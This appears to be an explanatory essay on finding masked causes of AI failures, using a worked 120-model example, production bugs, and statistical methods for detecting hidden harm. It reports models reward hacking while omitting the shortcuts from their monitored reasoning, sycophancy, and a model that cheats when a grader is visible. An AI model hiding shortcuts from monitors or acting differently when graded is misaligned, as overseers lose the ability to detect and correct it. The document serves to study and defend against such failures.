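Someone who judged the model by its reasoning would have thought shortcuts had become rarer, when they had probably become more common. If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. The model mentioned 89 of the first 100 and 80 of the later 126, so the number it left out rose from about 11 to 46.

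In this case, the penalty changed the evidence that a monitor would use to detect the failure, but nothing prevented the failure itself. The measured rate therefore fell without a matching fall in the true rate. In a comparable run after Google had hidden the model's thoughts, the mentions stayed roughly constant. This supports the view that pressure on the reasoning caused the drop, although two small runs are not enough to show how large the effect would be elsewhere.

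### Was it the old defect or the missing protection?

Anthropic's faulty method had been in place for months, but a workaround protected users from it until engineers removed that workaround. Either the faulty method or the removal could be called the cause of the bad answers. One way to compare them is to measure how much removing the workaround raises the failure rate, with and without the faulty method present. The failure rates given for the hidden bug are invented.

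| | Rise when P is removed, with C | Rise when P is removed, without C |
|---|---|---|
| 120-model example | 15% to 30% (+15) | 5% to 20% (+15) |
| P blocks every failure | 0% to 30% (+30) | 0% to 20% (+20) |
| Bug hidden by a workaround | 0% to 10% (+10) | 0% to 0% (0) |

One could blame the removal of the protection because that is what changed. In the 120-model example, it accounts for the whole rise, since dropping safety training adds 15 points whether or not the model has seen insecure code. On this view, the repair is to restore the protection, which is quick and doesn't require anyone to understand the defect. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt on the Sunday night after the release, and on Monday it began a full rollback to the earlier version that took about 24 hours.

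But restoring the protection leaves the defect in place, and the failure will come back if someone removes the protection again, which they may have good reason to do. Anthropic's engineers deleted a workaround for a problem they had fixed, without knowing that it also protected users from another one. The deletion can be a cause of the failure even if the engineers were not much at fault.

Those who blame the defect can point to the last row of the table, which shows that removing the workaround would have been harmless if the method for finding tokens had worked. On this view the repair is to fix the method, and Anthropic did so by switching to an exact but slightly less efficient calculation. It took the same approach to one of the other two bugs. From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to the wrong servers, initially about 0.8% of them. A routine change on 29 August to how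 the company spread requests over its servers raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. Anthropic fixed the problem by correcting the faulty routing.

Removing the data that contributed to a failure can discard useful information or fix only part of the problem. User feedback can push a model towards sycophancy, but OpenAI can also often use it to identify bad answers. In the 120-model example, if a laboratory has dropped safety training and its model now fails on 30% of prompts, deleting the insecure code would reduce the failure rate only to 20%. Restoring safety training would reduce it to 15%, and doing both would reduce it to 5%.

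The interventional criterion counts both the defect and the removal of the protection as causes of the hidden bug's failures, because changing either one would have prevented them. This suggests restoring the protection first to stop the harm, then fixing the defect, and then testing the system without the protection before removing it for users. The drawback of the criterion is that it can make the list of causes very long. For example, the batch size was also necessary for some of Anthropic's errors, but nobody would start the repair by changing it.

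"Both" seems to be the right answer for Anthropic's bug, because the entire rise depends on the defect and the removal together. In the 120-model example, the answer depends on whether the investigator is explaining the rise in the failure rate or its current level. Removing safety training explains the 15-point rise, while the insecure code helps explain why the rate is now 30% rather than 20%.

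Google's case needs a different fix, since removing the penalty would make the reasoning more informative but would not stop the shortcuts. According to the company policy quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google avoids training a model directly against the monitors that read its reasoning, but uses their findings to harden its systems. That could include closing the loopholes in training tasks that reward shortcuts.

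### Looking for a masked cause

Suppose an investigator suspects that insecure code in the training data caused the failure, but knows only that the 120 models fail equally often with and without it. The table lists the steps to take, roughly from least to most effort, and ends with the report.

| Step | Cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| List the protections that accompany the suspect property | Staff time and access to records | Protections that nobody recorded or recognised |
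| Break the results down by protection and type of prompt | Very little, if the developer kept the individual results | Harm in groups with too few models or prompts |
| Test with prompts that resemble the suspect data | New prompts and more testing | Cues that nobody thought of |
| Test with the protection removed | Little if an unprotected copy exists, otherwise retraining | Harm that appears only alongside the protection |
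| Train all four combinations of C and P | At least four training runs | Other factors, and developers' own responses to C |
| Report the size of effect that a flat result rules out | A short calculation | Any bias left out of the calculation |

An investigator checking the records of the 120 models would find that safety training was far more common among those with insecure code. Safety training that prevents 15 points of failure could therefore hide 10 points of harm, according to the masking formula.

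The list should include anything that might reduce the failure, whatever its original purpose. Anthropic's workaround, for example, was meant to deal with a different fault. Comparing copies of a model from successive stages of training can help show which stage a protection comes from. In an informal research update, a team at Google DeepMind traced most of the safety behaviours it studied in Gemini to pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, where a model imitates example answers, rather than to reinforcement learning. An investigator of such a model would want to know about every change to the example answers.

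### Breaking down the results

Sorting the 120 models by safety training reveals the 10-point harm in both rows. But each row has only 10 models on one side of the comparison. If failure rates vary between models with a standard deviation of 10 points, the margin of error in each row is about 7 points, so a 5-point harm could easily go unnoticed.

The type of prompt can matter as much as the type of model. Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to show less gender bias, then tested whether their answers about other characteristics changed too. Half of the test questions gave enough information to answer, and the model was supposed to say when a question did not. One question of the second kind described parents choosing between a male and a female preschool teacher and asked which teacher was good, with no information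 about either one's work.

With both kinds of question combined, accuracy rose for every characteristic in all three models. But on the questions without enough information, accuracy fell for physical appearance in all three models, and for sexual orientation and disability in Llama 3.1. Larger gains on the answerable questions hid these losses. In Mistral, for example, accuracy rose by an average of 26.4% on answerable questions and 2.8% on the others.

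Breaking results down this finely will produce some differences by chance. Nine characteristics besides gender, two kinds of question and three models gave 54 comparisons, of which about two or three would pass the usual 5% threshold even if the training had no effect. Chance is unlikely to explain the result on physical appearance, which was significant at the 0.1% level in each model. It more plausibly explains the result on disability, which was significant in only one model and only at the 5% level.

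Some of Mistral's improvement also came from following the answer format rather than from fairer answers. Before the training, it often failed to answer with a single letter, as the instructions required, and the test marked any other response wrong. On the unanswerable questions about physical appearance, its rate of valid answers rose by about 4%, but its accuracy fell. The share of its valid answers that were correct must therefore have fallen by more than the accuracy figures suggest.

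Paraschou and colleagues call their result an instance of Simpson's paradox. It fits the looser use of the term, for cases where some subgroups go against the overall trend, but it differs from the masking in the 120 models. In their study, the models answered the same questions before and after training, so the two kinds of question had the same weight in both averages, and harm on both kinds would have shown up in the total.

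Anthropic's routing bug is a reason to break results down by server as well. Sending 0.8% of requests to the wrong type of server would raise the overall failure rate by only 0.24 percentage points, even if the failure rate for those requests rose by 30 points. But about 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the bug had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users had a much worse experience than you would expect from the average.

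### Changing the prompts or removing the protection

To catch conditional misalignment, investigators need prompts that resemble the suspect data. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes how, in August 2026, Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find, many of which consisted of malformed tasks that can teach a model to cheat. On tests unrelated to hacking or grading, the model behaved no worse than the usual version, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot. The researchers could get it to do such things by telling it that it would be graded and making a grader clearly visible.

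If safety training had no effect on code-like prompts, the 60 models trained on insecure code would each fail on 30% of them, and the 60 trained without it would each fail on 20%. The harm would be visible without retraining. Comparing the two groups is essential because an odd prompt can cause failures by itself.

A large random sample of real conversations may catch some cues that nobody thought to test. Google DeepMind ran automated raters over a model's responses to 50,000 anonymised user prompts, but warned that many of the flagged responses were probably false alarms. So many false alarms can make a rare failure hard to see.

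Investigators can also test the models without their protection. If the laboratories kept copies from before safety training, those copies would show the full 10-point harm even on ordinary prompts. If the protection is a filter or a software workaround, switching it off in a closed test environment may be enough.

Such a test might have caught Anthropic's bug, but only with a batch size and model configuration that triggered it. It can also mislead a laboratory about its protected models if insecure code makes safety training work better, as in one variant of the example.

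### Training the four combinations

The most direct method is a two-by-two experiment. The investigator trains models with C alone, with P alone, with both and with neither, keeping the rest of the recipe the same, so the laboratories' habits can't link C to P. In the 120-model example, C would add 10 points with or without P, so the interaction (C's effect with P minus its effect without P) would be zero. If P blocked every failure, C would add 10 points without P and none with it, an interaction of −10. An interaction also explains why separate tests missed the problem in the invented example with two new reward signals. Models with neither signal or only one would pass a test for sycophancy, while a model with both would fail.

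The experiment needs more than four runs if the result varies between repeated runs of the same recipe. Suppose the standard deviation is σ and the investigator trains *n* models for each combination. The approximate margins of error are then:

average effect of C: **2σ / √n**

interaction: **4σ / √n**

With σ at 3 points and four models per combination (16 runs in total), the margins are 3 points for the average effect and 6 points for the interaction. Measuring the interaction as precisely as the average effect would take four times as many runs. But each model counts towards the estimates for both C and P, so the investigator doesn't need separate experiments for them.

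A laboratory can save money if insecure code enters early in training and safety training comes last. It can train one model with the code and one without, copy both, and give safety training to one copy of each. This requires two expensive early runs instead of four. Extra copies don't replace extra early runs, though, because copies of a model share any peculiarities of the run that produced it.

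Each additional suspected change doubles the number of combinations to test. OpenAI's update included at least three changes, which would make at least eight combinations, and ten changes would make 1,024. Removing one change at a time from the finished recipe requires fewer tests, but it misses redundant causes like the two sources of insecure code.

Even a complete two-by-two experiment measures only the direct effects of C, not its total effect when developers respond to the code as they usually would.

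### When small models are a poor substitute

Sixteen runs of a large model may cost too much, so a laboratory might use small models instead. If a harm appears in the small models, that is good evidence that the data can be dangerous. Finding no harm in them is much weaker evidence that the data is safe, particularly if the failure takes skill. A model that can't find a shortcut in a task won't take one, however much its training rewarded shortcuts. Training on insecure code also has little harmful effect on some very small models.

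The balance between harm and protection can also depend on model size. If safety training works better on small models than on large ones, it could hide the harm completely in a small experimental model but only partly in the larger deployed one. Models of similar size can also respond differently to the same training. Training against gender bias raised average accuracy by 14.5% in Mistral and by 3.7% in Qwen 2.5.

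Software faults also make the cause harder to find, because they can depend on how a developer runs a particular model. Anthropic confirmed the token bug in Claude Haiku 3.5 and received complaints about Claude Opus 3 that were consistent with it. It investigated Claude Sonnet 4 extensively but could not reproduce the bug there. It reversed the change for all three models.

An investigator can reduce the risk by repeating the two-by-two experiment at several model sizes. If insecure code adds 1 percentage point to the failure rate at 1 billion parameters and 4 points at 10 billion, the developer of a much larger model should not rely on the 1-point figure. It would then be worth training at least one pair of large models, one with the code and one without, to check whether the trend continues.

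### Reporting a flat result

The crude difference in the 120-model example is zero, with a margin of error of about 3.6 points given 60 models in each group and a standard deviation of 10 points. Since safety training could be hiding another 10 points of harm from insecure code, the comparison rules out only harm above about 13.6 points. The limit would be 3.6 points only if safety training were equally common in both groups.

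Finding no average effect in the 16-run experiment would be more informative, because it would rule out an average harm above about 3 points for that recipe, model size and set of test prompts. Unprotected models could still suffer a larger harm if the code helped protected ones, so the report should give the effect on each group as well as the average.

Ruling out a rare failure also takes many prompts. If a model never fails on 100 independent prompts, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, and ruling out a rate above 0.3% takes about 1,000 prompts without a failure. At a 3% failure rate, a service that answers a million prompts a day would fail on 30,000 of them.

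Finally, the report should name the kinds of failure the tests did not measure. Before the April 2025 release, OpenAI had good test results and a favourable user trial, but a few testers were uneasy. It relied on the results and released the model. A note that neither the tests nor the trial measured sycophancy would have been a reason to take the testers more seriously.
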